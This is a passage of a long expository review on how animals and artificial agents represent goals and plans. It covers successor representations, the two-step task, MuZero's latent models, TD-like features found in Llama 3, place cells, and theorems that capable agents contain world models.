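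A little evidence suggests that the brain has such stores. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey, which saw cues for different amounts of juice or banana. In seven of the neurons, the response depended on the kind of reward as well as its value to the monkey. One neuron that responded strongly to cues for juice fired below its resting rate at the cue for a large portion of banana, although this was the monkey's second-favourite reward. Most of the neurons seemed to respond to mixtures of the two kinds of reward. A simulation showed that the model can still learn the right values from mixed signals.

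These stores take up little memory. Millidge and colleagues tested their agent in a room of 36 squares with three objects, only one of which was worth reaching at a time. It did about as well as an agent with a successor representation, a table of which states follow which. The separate values took up 108 numbers (36 × 3), compared with 1,296 (36 × 36) for the table. Both agents did better than one with ordinary cached values, but they still needed some retraining whenever a different object became valuable.

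The need for retraining points to a limit in the model: its stored values depend on how the agent behaved while learning them. Millidge and colleagues show algebraically that the weighted sum equals the value that ordinary TD learning would reach under the new needs. But if a hungry agent always stopped for food on its way to water, its water values include the delay, and reweighting them can't recover the value of the direct route. This problem doesn't appear in the small maze because the maze has only one choice.

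Another experiment that Dayan describes is harder to reconcile with the model. Hungry rats learned to perform one action and then a second to get a food pellet. The experimenters later tested them without giving any pellets. Rats that had just eaten their fill performed the second action much less than hungry rats did, but the first just as often. They cut back on the first action only if they had previously eaten some of the pellets while full. In Reward Bases, a lower need for food reduces the value of both actions by the same proportion, so the full rats should have performed both less often even without that experience. The model therefore fits an animal's approach to a signal for food better than it fits the early steps of a learned sequence.

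### Habits that pass for planning

Even without richer values, an agent can look as though it plans if it responds to a richer description of its situation. The clearest demonstration uses the *two-step task*, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011 to separate model-free from model-based choice.

In the original version, a person first chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A leads to state a on 70% of trials and to state b on the other 30%, while action B leads to state b on 70% and to state a on 30%. In either state, the person makes a second choice, which may bring a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

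Trials on which a reward follows a rare transition help distinguish model-free from model-based agents. Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly arrives in b and gets a reward. A simple model-free agent credits A and tends to repeat it. A model-based agent credits b and tends to switch to B, which usually leads there. Experimenters therefore treat switching after such trials as a sign of planning.

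Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that this sign can mislead. They found that planning brings little benefit in the original task. With the best settings, their simple model-free agent got a reward on 55.8% of trials and their model-based agent on 55.7%. They then devised a reduced version to make planning worthwhile. The usual transition happens on 80% of trials, the agent makes no second choice, and one state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. These reward probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version, the simple model-free agent got a reward on 59.4% of trials and the model-based agent on 64.9%.

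The reduced task created a new problem, however. The simple agent now repeated its choice more often after a rewarded common transition than after a rewarded rare one, even though its learning rule ignores transitions. This happened because rewarded rare transitions tend to follow the worse choice, and the agent tends to make the worse choice when its two stored values are close, which also makes it more likely to switch on the next trial. Akam and colleagues could remove this effect by adding to the analysis whether the choice had been the better one.

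That correction did not work for a second agent, which they called *reward-as-cue*. This agent treats the end of the previous trial as a stimulus, and learns a separate pair of action values for each of the four ways a trial can end. It ends up with a fixed rule:

- after a reward in a, or no reward in b, choose A;
- after a reward in b, or no reward in a, choose B.

This is a stimulus-response habit, but the agent has to remember the stimulus. The rule never changes, even when the good and bad states swap. Yet the agent switches after a rewarded rare transition, as a planner would, because a reward in b always leads it to choose B.

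A third agent, *latent-state*, assumes that either a or b is currently the good state. If it begins undecided and gets a reward in a, the odds that a is the good state become 4 to 1, because the good state gives a reward four times as often as the bad one. A second reward in a makes the odds 16 to 1. A visit to a without reward then brings them back to 4 to 1, so the agent still favours A, whereas the reward-as-cue agent would already have switched. The latent-state agent also allows for a small chance that the states have swapped, which lowers the odds slightly. It infers which situation it is in and makes the choice that belongs to that situation, without working out where A or B will lead.

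The table compares the agents in the reduced task. Akam and colleagues report that the reward-as-cue agent beat the simple model-free agents. Its exact score follows from the task's probabilities, as does the score of an agent that always knew which state was good.

| Agent | What guides its choice | Fraction of trials rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 0.5 |
| Simple model-free | One value each for A and B | 0.594 |
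| Reward-as-cue | How the last trial ended | 0.604 (calculated) |
| Latent-state | Belief about which state is good | Not significantly different from model-based |
| Model-based | Values of a and b, and what leads to them | 0.649 |
| Perfect knowledge | Always knows the good state | 0.68 (calculated) |

A longer record of choices identifies the reward-as-cue agent, since only the last trial affects its choices. The latent-state agent is much harder to tell from a planner. Akam and colleagues distinguished the two by checking which agent's rules fitted the choices better, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, whereas people usually complete about 200 trials. People have also usually been told how the task works, so Akam and colleagues doubt that most of the apparent planning in human experiments is really habit. They worry more about animal experiments, because animals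 often train for a long time.

Some evidence suggests that animals learn richer descriptions of a task. *Learning the structure of the world*, a 2019 study of rats making a sequence of choices, found that the rats began with a simple division of the task into states and later adopted one that matched the task's real structure. The study could not determine how much model-free values then guided the rats' choices, because the experimenters never changed what the outcomes were worth.

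The latent-state agent is weaker evidence for the S-R side than it first appears. Akam and colleagues built into it the two possible situations, how often each state led to reward in each situation, and which action to choose. They did not show that model-free learning could acquire this knowledge. They call the latent state "a form of world model", though not one that predicts what an action will lead to. An S-R theorist can still call the latent state a stimulus, but if a stimulus can be an inference about the hidden state of the world, the claim that animals learn only responses to stimuli rules out much less than it did in Hull's time.

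They also suggested a better test, in which the transitions reverse as well, so that A sometimes becomes the usual way to b. A reward in b would then no longer indicate that B is the right choice. A model-based agent would only need to update its record of what leads where, while the latent-state agent would need a separate situation for each combination of good state and transition pattern.

### Latent states trained on reward

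Akam and colleagues designed their latent state by hand, but agents based on neural networks can learn their own latent states. The best-known example is MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020. MuZero matched the best earlier programs at Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules in advance, and also learned to play Atari video games.

One part of MuZero's network turns observations into a latent state, a list of numbers. A second part takes a latent state and a possible action and predicts the next latent state and the reward. A third part gives each latent state a value and a policy, meaning a set of preferences among the available actions. Before each move, MuZero uses these parts to simulate many sequences of actions, and it tends to choose the next action that its search explored most.

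During training, MuZero runs its model a few steps ahead alongside a record of real play. The network is adjusted to make the predicted rewards match the real ones, the predicted values match the later rewards plus an estimate of value, and the predicted policy match the results of the search. Training does not require a latent state to resemble the scene it stands for. Researchers call such a model *value-equivalent* if it gives the right values, even if it gets other things wrong.

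If the food and the water in the small maze were both worth 10, the two corridors would have equal values and lead to equal rewards. MuZero could then use one latent state for both corridors and another for both boxes without making any errors in training. It might still represent them differently, but its training would not favor doing so. An agent can therefore look several steps ahead without representing which outcome it is heading for.

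Hull's pure stimulus acts are loosely similar to these latent states. They too form an internal series that can run ahead of the events it came from without resembling them. But Hull's series has only one order, whereas MuZero can try several actions from the same latent state and compare the results. This makes MuZero model-based by the usual definition, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) still classes it as a world model designed for planning. Several groups have tried to measure experimentally how much the model contributes.

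He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 more on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions produced. The predictions were accurate over a few steps but grew worse with each further step, even for the agent's usual behaviour. They were worse still for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the two control problems, models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies the same agents learned later.

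He and colleagues then tested whether the model alone was enough to find good actions. They made the search ignore the agent's learned preferences and replaced the stored values at the end of each line of search with random play inside the model. This search worked to some extent for the pole and failed completely for the spacecraft and Breakout. When they restored the learned preferences, the search improved on the preferences alone in the two control problems, though much less than a search using the true rules did. It gave no improvement in Breakout. The preferences help partly because they keep the search close to familiar actions, where the model makes smaller errors.

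A rat with Tolman's strip-map would be in a similar position, since it knows its usual route and little else. Jinke He and colleagues suggest that the model may help mainly by letting MuZero represent values and policies more richly, and less by finding new courses of action. That would make the model more of a mediator than a map. They offer this as speculation, however, and the complete agent, with its stored values, played substantially better when it searched than when it acted directly on its learned policy.

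Other studies looked at the latent states themselves. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that MuZero's latent states strongly warped the layout of the real states they represented. In one experiment, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) also trained the model to predict observations. This made the model slightly more accurate but didn't change MuZero's behaviour in any important way, so the missing detail about the scene doesn't seem to have limited the agent. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that the latent states were better in two board games than in three Atari games, and that planning could correct many of the model's errors. That study also trained the model to reconstruct observations, so its latent states may contain more about the scene than an ordinary MuZero's would.

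In 2022 researchers extended MuZero to environments where chance affects what happens next, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts. The underlying problem remains, however. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a MuZero model may be excellent for the agent's current policy but much less reliable for a very different one.

### Temporal-difference features in a language model

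A network may also develop signals like those of TD learning without being trained by reinforcement. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for such signals in Meta's Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict the next piece of a text. They presented their tasks to the model as text.

The first was a deterministic version of the two-step task. Llama chose left or right to reach an "apple" or "orange" state, then chose again to get a reward. It played 100 games of 30 rounds each, with random choices in the first seven rounds. Llama often found the best sequence of choices, and a Q-learning model described its choices better than a model that considered only the immediate reward. A smaller version of Llama did no better than chance.

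Demircan and colleagues examined the network with *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that re-describe a model's internal activity as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the 34th of Llama's 80 layers, they found a feature that rose and fell with the Q-learning model's prediction error. The correlation was 0.58, so the prediction error accounts for about a third of the feature's variation. The feature jumped when a reward or a transition changed unexpectedly.

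They then switched off the TD feature, and Llama earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Its choices did not become less like Q-learning when they switched off a control feature, the one in the same layer most weakly correlated with the prediction error. When they held the TD feature at a strongly negative value, features in later layers matched the predicted values and errors less well. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation alone because they show that Llama uses the feature. The comparison with the control feature would be more convincing if it had been as active as the TD feature, since switching off a feature unrelated to the task might have little effect on anything.

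A second task gave a similar result. Llama was given the moves of Q-learning agents navigating a 25-square grid and had to predict their next moves. Switching off four features that correlated at 0.75 or higher with the prediction error made Llama's predictions clearly worse, whereas switching off four control features had very little effect.

We can learn little about goals from these features. A prediction error indicates whether things are going better or worse than expected, but not what the model expected to find. Demircan and colleagues also trained new autoencoders for each task and studied only Llama, so it isn't clear how general the features are or how Llama computes them.

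Demircan and colleagues' last experiment had no rewards. Llama read the places visited on a random walk through a network of three clusters and had to predict the next place. The researchers used a version of the TD rule in which the agent learns to predict the places it will visit, with sooner visits counting for more. Llama's features matched those long-range predictions (a correlation of up to 0.62) better than they matched a plain record of which place follows which (up to 0.49). Switching off the feature that best tracked the errors in these predictions reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% and made the three clusters less distinct in the next layer. An agent can therefore use the same rule that spreads a single number back from food to learn how places are connected.

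## The successor representation: between habit and map

The predictions of places found in Llama have the form of a *successor representation* (SR), a stored table of how often an agent will visit each state from its current one, with later visits counting for less. Dayan (1993) introduced it in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* to help agents generalise. If two states lead to similar states, an agent should represent them alike, so that what it learns about one carries over to the other.

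Later researchers treated the SR as a third kind of knowledge, different from both cached values and a model. *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman) calls it a "third solution" to the problem of predicting reward. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) argues that it could produce much of the behaviour that psychologists had taken as evidence of a full model, even though an agent can learn it by temporal-difference (TD) learning. An agent with an SR has only a summary of where its actions lead, and that summary assumes it will keep behaving as it usually does.

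### The table and its learning rule

The table is usually called M. Its entry for a starting state s and any other state j is

M(s, j) = E[Σ γᵗ I(sₜ = j)],

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Here sₜ is the state the agent is in after t steps, and I(sₜ = j) is 1 if that state is j and 0 if it isn't. A visit to j after t steps therefore adds γᵗ, the discount factor multiplied by itself t times. E stands for the average over everything that could happen under the agent's policy.

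To choose between actions, the agent needs a separate row for each action. For the small maze, with food in F on the left, water in W on the right and a discount factor of 0.9, the table looks like this:

| From | S | L | F | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, going left | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| S, going right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| L | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
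| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The present state counts as a visit, which is why each row contains a 1. (The review *Predictive representations* (2024) starts counting one step later, so its entry for F from S would be 0.9. Values then leave out the reward of the present state.)

The agent learns the table with the TD rule, but with visits in place of rewards. After a step from s to the next state s′, it updates the entry for every state j:

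M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + η[I(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)].

Suppose that each state at first predicts only itself and that the learning rate η is 0.5. The first run to the left raises M(L, F) from 0 to 0.45. The entry for F from S, going left, stays at 0 until the second run, when it rises to 0.20. It reaches 0.66 after five runs and 0.80 after ten. The agent would learn the same numbers in an empty maze, because the learning rule does not use reward. Researchers have often assumed that people also learn an SR this way, by TD learning, but *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* says it is still unknown how people acquire one.

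The agent keeps a separate record of the reward in each state, r(j). To get a value, it multiplies each entry in a row by the reward in that state and adds up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s, j) r(j).

In short form, V = MR, where V is the list of values and R is the list of rewards (not the corridor). To value an action, the agent does the same sum with that action's row. Going left is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and going right is worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. The other two kinds of agent reach the same values, but the SR agent gets them in a single calculation, without simulating a walk through the maze.

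### New rewards and new layouts

Suppose an experimenter then puts the trained agent directly into F, where it finds that the food is now worthless and lowers its recorded reward for F from 10 to 0. Back at S, it recomputes the values of going left and right as 0 and 0.81 and goes right, although it has made no new runs from S. A model-free agent that stores only the old values, 8.1 and 0.81, would still go left.

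Suppose instead that the food keeps its value but the experimenter swaps the two boxes, so that L leads to the water and R to the food. The agent learns this on runs that start in the corridors, never at S. Its rows for L and R come to match the new layout, but its rows for S do not change, because the rule updates a state's row only when the agent leaves that state. M(S, left, F) is still 0.81, so the agent still values going left at 8.1 and walks to the water.

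| What changed | Cached values | SR | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.1 and 0.81: left | 8.1 and 0.81: left | 8.1 and 0.81: left |
| Food worthless | 8.1 and 0.81: left | 0 and 0.81: right | 0 and 0.81: right |
| Boxes exchanged | 8.1 and 0.81: left | 8.1 and 0.81: left | 0.81 and 8.1: right |

Each cell gives the values of going left and right on the first choice at S after the change.

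The SR agent may also be slow to correct itself. With a learning rate of 0.5, its first run to the left after the exchange lowers the value of that turn from 8.1 to 4.46, and the next lowers it to 2.63. Further runs bring the value closer to 0.81 but never below it. Since the outdated value of going right is also 0.81, an agent that always took the turn with the higher value would keep going left forever. It needs to try the right turn occasionally, as most reinforcement-learning agents do. After two runs to the left, one run to the right is enough to change its preference, because it raises the value of going right to 4.46.

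### Why the table depends on the policy

M also depends on how the agent behaved while learning the table. If an agent with only one row for S always went left, that row would contain 0.81 for F and 0 for W. If it chose by coin toss, both entries would be 0.405. Separate rows for left and right remove the dependence on how the agent chose at S, but not on how it chose later.

In a variation, corridor R also leads to a third box, X, which has always been empty. The agent has learned to go from R to the water every time, so its entry for X from S is 0. The experimenter now puts food worth 20 in X and places the agent there to find it. A model-based agent would work out that going right is worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. The SR agent has also learned how good X is, but its table still covers only the places it used to go. It values going right at 0.81 × 1 + 0 × 20 = 0.81, so it goes left for its usual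 8.1.

Russek and colleagues simulated a larger version of this problem. Their agent learned to reach a reward from two starting points, and they then showed it a bigger reward elsewhere. From one of the starting points it still headed for the smaller one. They tried two remedies. In one, the agent stores T, a table of how likely each state is to follow each other state under its old policy, and works out M afresh before every choice:

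M = (I − γT)⁻¹.

Here I is the table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and the exponent means the matrix inverse. This agent can adapt when the boxes are swapped, because it only has to correct the steps out of L and R. It would still ignore X, because T contains the old habit of going from R to W.

In the other remedy, the agent replays remembered steps between choices and updates its table as if it would always take the best available action. After 10,000 replayed steps, it took the best route to the bigger reward. With too little replay, it had the same limits as an ordinary SR agent. An agent like this can match a planner in these mazes, but it does the computation in advance, so how flexible it looks depends on how much time it has had for replay.

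Researchers are still working on both weaknesses. Yu and Lengyel (2026), in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, build their predictions from longer stretches of behaviour, which makes them less sensitive to changes of policy. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) addresses a narrower form of the changed-layout problem, in which only the odds of moving between places change. In its experiments, an agent moves around a grid where each step may push it sideways, and the researchers test it with probabilities of a sideways push that it did not meet in training. In one test they give the agent the true probabilities, so it does not have to discover the change.

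These limits explain why people disagree about what to call the SR. Stachenfeld and colleagues call it a predictive map. Russek and colleagues question whether even the TD version is model-free, since M is a kind of long-run model of which states follow which. But Ida Momennejad and colleagues, who tested how people respond to changes in reward and layout, described relying on it as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit."

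The case for "habit" is that each entry combines probability and delay, which a planner would keep separate. An entry of 0.81 could mean that the agent is certain to reach F in two steps, or that it has a 90% chance of getting there in one. The whole table still contains the difference, since anyone with an accurate and complete M could invert the formula and recover T. But the agent never does that calculation and only multiplies one row of M by the rewards.

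Tolman's side needed a cognitive map that works for goals and routes that have never brought reward. An SR works for such goals if the agent's usual behaviour passes through them, but it fails for routes the agent has been avoiding. If the agent has settled into one route, its SR table is much like Tolman's strip-map, and a rat with such a table would do badly when that route closed.

### One column and the anticipatory goal response

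The columns of M are more directly relevant to Hull's theory than the rows. The column for F contains 1 at F, 0.9 at L, 0.81 at S for going left, and 0 everywhere on the water side. Hull's anticipatory goal response, r_G, was supposed to have much the same profile. It belongs to one goal, starts at that goal, moves back along the route with practice, and is weaker further from the goal.

Deutsch's objection that a different reward would maintain the old r_G also does not apply to the column. In an SR, replacing the food in F with water changes r(F) but not the column, so the agent's expectation of getting to F stays correct. However, the column is specific to a state, not necessarily to a food. An agent would expect one food rather than another only if it treated "F with the first food" and "F with the second" as different states.

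Hull's r_G also differs from a column of M in that hunger evokes it and it weakens when the food stops coming. The column forms without hunger or food, and it stays the same as long as the agent keeps visiting F, even if F is empty. The sensation that r_G produces also prompts movements directly, whereas a column affects choices only when the agent multiplies it by a reward. Hull's r_G combines the expectation of reaching the goal with the attraction of what is there, while an SR keeps the two separate.

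The closest formal counterpart to r_G comes from a theory of addiction. Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021), in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, modelled a person whose SR has shrunk to the column for the goal. The person passes through ten states on the way to a reward, such as clearing the desk after work, catching a train and finally ordering a beer at a favourite pub. For state number k, the person stores

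x(k) = γ¹⁰⁻ᵏ.

With the main discount factor of 0.97, x rises from 0.76 in the first state to 1 at the goal. The value of each state k is w × x(k), where w is a single number for how good the goal is. The person learns w from prediction errors.

Shimomura and colleagues suppose that after years of never resisting, x becomes rigid, so that only w can still change. The person then tries to give up, and now stays put in each state before the goal with a probability of 0.75 instead of going on. Each trip then has an average of 27 delays.

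An agent with ordinary cached values would adjust to this. The early states would lose value because the reward is now further off, and the reward would come as no surprise. The person with the rigid column can't lower x, so every delay lowers w a little instead. By the time the person reaches the pub, w is too low, so the beer is better than expected on every trip. For a reward of 1, a rough calculation from the model's settings gives a lasting prediction error of about 0.4. Some theories of drug addiction propose a similar error that never fades, caused by the drug's direct effect on dopamine, but here it arises without any drug.

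Punishment that comes after the goal has no effect in this model either. The person never goes back from the hangover to the beer within a trip, so x is 0 in the hangover state. Because the update to w is proportional to x, a bad hangover leaves w unchanged. In an ordinary agent, the punishment would spread back along the route and lower the value of setting out.

The model is a hypothesis supported by simulations. Shimomura and colleagues did not model how the column becomes rigid or fit the model to data from addicted people. But they had good reason to look beyond ordinary habits, since people with addictions often still adjust their behavior when the reward loses its value. The model allows for this because lowering w lowers the value of every state on the route at once.

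In the theories of the 1950s, x would be r_G and w would be close to K, Spence's term for the pull of an expected reward. But with only one column, an expectation of the goal is hard to distinguish from a plain cached value, because w × x(k) is exactly what a model-free agent would store for each state as long as the person never resists. The two differ only when something changes. For example, a new w rescales all ten values together, while cached values have to adjust one by one. A signal that rises steadily as an animal or a network nears its goal is therefore poor evidence that the animal or network represents that goal.

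### Keeping what is wanted separate

A full table has as many entries as the number of states squared, which is hopeless for a robot with a camera. *Successor features*, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, get round this by predicting features of states and not the states themselves. *Predictive representations* sets out the method, which takes three formulas (here again counting the present state):

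ψ(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

r(s) = φ(s) · w

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The list φ(s) (phi) describes state s by its features. The list ψ(s, a) (psi) gives the discounted amount of each feature that the agent expects after taking action a in state s. The list w gives the worth of each feature in the current task, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If there is one feature for each state, ψ is a row of M and w is the list of rewards.

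Suppose the features in the small maze are food and water. Going left then has ψ = (0.81, 0) and going right has ψ = (0, 0.81). With w = (10, 1), the values are 8.1 and 0.81, as before. An agent that wants only water sets w to (0, 1) and goes right. In Reward Bases, the model that caches a separate value for each need, those values are successor features of this kind, with the animal's needs as w.

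An agent can also keep a separate set of predictions for each of several policies. In an example from the review, one policy opens a fridge and is likely to reveal milk and an apple, and another opens a drawer containing a fork and a knife. If the new task is to get milk, the agent multiplies each policy's predictions by a w that values milk, and opens the fridge. It can do this even if nobody has ever rewarded it for finding milk. But w can express preferences only among features the agent already predicts. An agent whose features were food and water could not use w to look for a red box.

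*Goal-conditioned* methods instead use a state as the goal and give it to the agent's policy as an extra input. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) explains that if the agent gets a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else, the value of an action is its entry in the goal's column of the SR. For the goal F, going left from S is worth 0.81 and going right is worth 0.

In contrastive reinforcement learning, the method used in that study, the agent trains two networks instead of storing columns. One turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a goal. Multiplying the two lists should give a high result if the goal came later in the same run, and a low one if it is a state picked at random. States a few steps ahead appear in training more often than distant ones, which has the same effect as discounting. The trained agent can then estimate an entry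 for goals it never pursued in training.

*BeJEPA* (2026) applies a related method to controlling a humanoid body. The target is a goal embedding, a list of numbers that describes the state the body should reach, and the reward is how closely the current state matches it. A network predicts the average description of the states the agent will pass through while pursuing that goal, and multiplying this prediction by the goal embedding gives the expected return. The prediction changes with the goal, which eases the problem of policy dependence. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the predictions an agent needs for choosing intermediate goals from a single successor measure, the version of the SR for continuous spaces.

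In all these methods, a separate list of numbers, either w or the goal embedding, specifies what the agent pursues, so that list is an obvious candidate for a goal representation.

Some of these agents combine routes in a way that both Hull and Tolman wanted to explain. Suppose an agent sees one run from A through a crossing to B and another from C through the same crossing to D. An agent that merely imitates runs often can't get from A to D, because no run in its training did. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, trained imitating agents to represent a distant goal much as they represent the places on the way to it. At A, the agent then represents the goal D much like the crossing, which it has learned to reach. They had the network predict its own representation of a state a random number of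 steps ahead, so that it would learn connections between distant states as well as neighbouring ones. In the simplest case, with a limited number of states and one policy, this approximates the SR.

On a set of difficult tasks, their method did better on average than the alternatives, without explicit planning. But the improvement may not come from what the goal representation contains. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that such comparisons usually change both the training procedure and the resulting representation, so they can't show which made the difference.

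### Place cells as a predictive map

The best-known evidence that brains store an SR comes from *place cells*, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that these cells signal where the animal is about to be, rather than where it is now, as the traditional view holds. On their account, the cell for F fires in proportion to the column for F, so it would be most active in F, slightly less in L and less again at S. At any moment, all the cells together would give the row for the animal's present state.

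This account explains why place fields, the areas in which the cells fire, stretch backwards when rats keep running the same way along a track. The rat comes to predict each place from further away, so the cell for that place starts firing earlier. The account also fits results from a detour maze, where a new barrier changed nearby fields much more than distant ones. It fits less well near rewards, where the SR predicts that place fields should be both more numerous and larger. In a ring-shaped pool with a hidden platform, more fields lay around the platform than elsewhere, but they were no larger. Stachenfeld and colleagues admit that their account is incomplete on this point.

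A barrier changes what a rat sees and feels as well as where it can go. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, therefore changed the connections in a maze without changing its shape. Five rats moved between four identical boxes through doors they could push open, and the experimenters locked some of the doors in one or both directions. The rats soon pushed less on locked doors, so they had learned the new connections, but their place cells hardly reacted. Of 56 cells with a field near a door locked both ways, only three changed in a way that could reflect the new connections, no more than chance would explain. Locking a door changes which places can follow which, so this is strong evidence that these cells do not contain the table the rats were using.

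The table may instead be in the subiculum, which receives the main output of the hippocampus. In *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026) treated place cells as the features φ and computed successor features from the paths of real rats and mice, which spend much of their time running along walls and sitting in corners. The results resembled recorded subicular cells, many of which fire along walls or in corners. By one common criterion, 41% of the recorded cells and 36% of the simulated ones counted as boundary cells. The subicular cells also seemed to predict further ahead than place cells do. If the subiculum holds the predictions, place cells could signal mainly location, which would fit what happened with the locked doors. A direct test would be to record from the subiculum while a rat learns that a familiar door no longer opens.

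## The case that trained agents contain maps and plans

Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948). He thought the rat's brain was more like a "map control room" than the telephone switchboard he attributed to S-R theorists, which connects calls from the senses to messages for the muscles. In his view, the brain turns incoming signals into a tentative map "indicating routes and paths and environmental relationships", and this map determines how the animal responds. A rat can therefore turn differently at the same junction depending on what else it knows.

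Most psychologists now read Tolman's "cognitive map" as a claim about something stored in the rat's head. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that Tolman meant the map as a metaphor, or as a diagram of the causes of behaviour. Tolman hardly mentioned maps in the last 12 years of his career, and in 1959 he described beliefs, expectancies and representations as "merely an aid to thinking". In 1948 he wrote that something like a "field map" forms in the rat's brain, but Delmore replies that "field map" was Tolman's usual term for a kind of diagram. Delmore's reading fits Tolman's later views well, but it is harder to reconcile with the 1948 passage, which is explicitly about brain processes.

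In 1948, nobody could look inside a rat's brain to test whether Tolman was literally right that it contained a map. Researchers can test a modern version of his thesis on trained networks, because they can record and change every internal value. This version claims that an agent trained only to succeed at its tasks can develop a model of its environment even if, unlike MuZero, it was not given a component for that purpose.

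### A theorem about agents with many goals

One argument for this thesis is mathematical. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach enough multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their agent receives a goal as an input, along with what it observes. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "get to L at some point, then be in F at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The theorem makes these assumptions:

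- The environment has a limited number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the odds of each transition never change.
- The agent always sees which state it is in, and does not choose at random.
- For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in state s leads to state s′. Someone who knows nothing about the environment can then work out an estimate, P̂, from the agent's choices alone, and the error is limited:

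|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes and the agent must push it ten times. Turning left first is a bet that the door will open at most k times, and turning right first is a bet that it will open more than k times. The agent succeeds if its bet is correct. Turning left has a 35% chance of winning when k is 6 and a 62% chance when k is 7, so a perfect agent turns right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. An observer who sees where the agent switches can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time.

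An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different point, so the estimate is less exact. If δ is 0.1 and the true probability is 0.5, the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.105 for n = 51, but by only 0.033 for n = 501. The estimate is less informative for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.021 at n = 51, which is more than the probability itself, so an agent could be this capable without allowing for the transition at all.

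Richens and colleagues also proved that agents concerned only with their next step need no such model, so the need for one comes from long sequences of steps. The transition probabilities can't be inferred from the choices of an agent that looks only one step ahead, even if those choices are all optimal.

The method also worked in an experiment on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The models recovered from these agents were still accurate on average. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case.

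Others have since relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't always see where they are, though with a looser limit on the error. Cifuentes admits that the result is counterintuitive, because it holds even if every place looks the same. In such a world the agent can do no better than wander at random, and its knowledge affects only its opening bet, which it could win without being able to tell. If the goals concerned what the agent sees and not where it is, it would need no model of such a world. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, study the case where each run starts afresh. The model in that case predicts the agent's observations.

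A more practical worry is that real agents are good at some goals and bad at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) considered agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the present state. They proved that if such an agent is imperfect, no limit below 100% on its failure rate can hold at every depth. The original theorem still stands, because it covers goals only up to a fixed depth, but few agents will satisfy its assumptions for very deep goals. Lu and colleagues offer a guarantee for one transition at a time. An agent that does well on goals depending only on the door must be accurate about the door, whatever it gets wrong elsewhere. With n = 51, δ = 0.1 and a probability of 0.5, their limit on the error is 0.043 instead of 0.105. However, their procedure for certifying a transition needs the true probability as an input, so only someone who already knows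 how the door behaves can use it.

An S-R theorist can accept all this mathematics. A few habits are enough to produce the bets about the door. The goal can serve as the stimulus, and reward can strengthen a left turn whenever k is 7 or more and a right turn whenever it is less. The agent then stores no separate record of how often the door opens, although an observer can still calculate the 70% from its habits. Richens and colleagues themselves say the theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

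This reply gets less plausible as the number of goals grows, because storing a separate habit for every goal would require an enormous table, while a single model would serve for all of them. But the theorem doesn't show that agents store what they know in the most economical way, so researchers have to look inside an agent to find out how it does.

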